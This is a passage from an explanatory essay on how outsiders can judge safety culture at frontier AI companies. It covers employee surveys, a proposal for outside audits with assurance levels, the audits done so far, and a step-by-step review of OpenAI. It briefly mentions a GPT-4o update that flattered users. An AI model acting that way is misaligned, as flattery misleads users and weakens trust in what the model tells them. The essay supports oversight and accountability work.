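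This survey is weak evidence about frontier developers. A company called Movchan Agency ran it, and "AI workers" is a much broader group than the staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who once let an exaggerated product claim pass would count towards the 82%. The answers about equity are still interesting because they match the incentive that OpenAI's old exit agreements created.

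AIWI, the non-profit that campaigns for published whistleblowing policies, is running a more relevant survey. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks what concerns they have, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. Coventry University's ethics board approved it. AIWI says it will publish a report but will not rank the companies. Staff therefore have less reason to flatter or punish their employer, but the results may not help an outsider judge a particular company.

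To verify that anonymous respondents work at these companies, AIWI relies on how it recruits them, how they move through the questionnaire, and trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. These checks would probably stop a casual impostor, but not a recent employee with a grudge or a loyal employee whose manager suggested taking part. Every question is optional, including the one about the employer.

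Companies may also resist outside surveys. According to Transformer, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. One insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an AIWI post, knew little about their company's reporting procedures and added that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". People who feel this way are among the least likely to fill in a survey, so the results may understate the problem.

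### What an audit would add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify developers' safety and security claims using secure access to non-public information, so they wouldn't have to rely on what staff volunteer. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions, because a company can make dangerous mistakes even when its model passes every test.

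The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the audit offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of risks across the company, with more internal information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
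| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level, auditors could inspect models' internals, training processes, how computing power is allocated, and governance records, and could interview staff. In the case of the half-finished safety test, an auditor could compare the test log with the release checklist, read the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch, and talk to the engineer in private. The auditor could then check each source against the others, which no public document allows.

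Brundage and colleagues say auditors should periodically assess safety culture in depth, along with other matters that change slowly. Major events, such as a new release or a serious incident, would lead to extra reviews, and automatic monitoring would cover anything that changes daily. Findings would expire once the assumptions behind them no longer held. Companies could correct factual errors before publication, and the public might see only a summary while the board received the full report.

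Auditors' independence matters as much as their access. An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The proposal would therefore require auditors to disclose financial relationships and use standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. It would also impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry. Finally, it calls for new ways of paying auditors and a body to oversee them, like the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

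Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or certify products and could gain business if audits became normal. That is a reason to examine their recommendations carefully, though the same people know best what current evaluations lack. The paper also acknowledges that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Audits of safety culture would be especially prone to this, because it is much easier to confirm that a company held a training course than to find out whether anyone changed their behaviour.

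Evidence from other industries suggests that outside inspection can make workplaces safer. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* pools 12 studies and finds a 25% lower risk of injury in workplaces that labour inspectors had visited than in others. The margin of error for that reduction runs from 3% to 43%, results varied greatly between studies, and the two most recent studies found a reduction of only 11%. Labour inspectors also work for the state and can often impose penalties, so a private auditor hired by the company may have less effect.

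### Which audits have taken place

By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found almost no independent review of developers' safety evaluations. They cited "no independent audit and minimal external footprint" at Anthropic and "no formal audit" at Google DeepMind. Outsiders had tested some models before release, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI had offered to pay testers, which the Institute believes limits the testers' independence.

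The closest thing to an audit since then is METR's visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. The investigators had the kind of access to internal records that the auditing proposal recommends, but the visit covered a single incident, and OpenAI set the questions. METR's later agreement with Anthropic also began with particular incidents, and the regular outside review in Anthropic's framework covers only procedure.

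None of these reviews aimed to find out whether staff across the company feel able to object to a release. The published terms for the auditors promised to the White House don't require them to investigate this, and Illinois's future audits will test compliance with a law that contains little about culture.

### A procedure for examining one company

A reader with a few days can still form a useful judgement from public sources. The steps below use OpenAI as an example because it has published a lot and others have written a lot about it.

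1. **Read the current safety framework.** Note its version and date, who can stop a release, and any promises precise enough to break. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives its Safety Advisory Group an advisory role and lets the leadership decide without it. At this point you know what the company has committed to in writing, and nothing yet about what it does.

2. **Compare it with older versions and with the law.** A promise that the law requires of everyone doesn't distinguish one company from another. A promise that has become weaker shows that the company wanted more freedom, though not how it has used it. One of the Institute's reviewers observed that OpenAI's updated framework leaves room to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently.

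3. **Follow one concern through the reporting policy.** Take an engineer who finds that colleagues skipped a test, and look for the person who receives the report, the deadline, the right of appeal and the routes outside the company. OpenAI's policy sets target times for acknowledging reports of misconduct and updating the people who made them, but it offers no right of appeal. You can now say which protections staff could point to in a dispute, but not whether managers respect them.

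4. **Look for numbers.** Search for a staff survey with its response rate, the number of internal reports and their outcomes, and the size of the safety teams. Put anything you find through the four tests of a disclosure, from whether it is specific to whether it includes bad news. OpenAI publishes none of these figures. Since its main competitors don't publish them either, the right conclusion is that the question remains open.

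5. **Check one of the company's own accounts of a lapse against somebody else's.** In the case of the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI disclosed its testers' doubts, but employees told *The New York Times* of a more specific warning that the company had left out. This comparison supports a judgement about that account, and some caution about the next one.

6. **Search for people who could contradict the company.** These include current and former staff, outside evaluators, courts and regulators. The Index's grading sheets are a good starting point because they list known cases with links. Count original sources, since ten articles about one open letter are a single piece of evidence. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, which is far better than one but still a tiny fraction of the people at the two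 companies. Serving staff who speak under their own names deserve extra weight. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key staff still at Anthropic endorsed a departing colleague's warning, and an outsider could look for anything similar at OpenAI. A specific, confirmed contradiction justifies distrust of the promise it concerns. Finding none is weak reassurance if staff have reason to keep quiet.

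7. **Write a dated conclusion that keeps promises, known events and staff experience apart.** For OpenAI in December 2026, it might read: "The company has detailed procedures for raising concerns. In one case that it has admitted, and another that the press has reported, it went ahead despite warnings from its own people. How often this happens, and how most staff feel about objecting, is unknown." Add what would change your mind, such as a survey that nearly all staff answered, or an audit that included private interviews with the safety teams.
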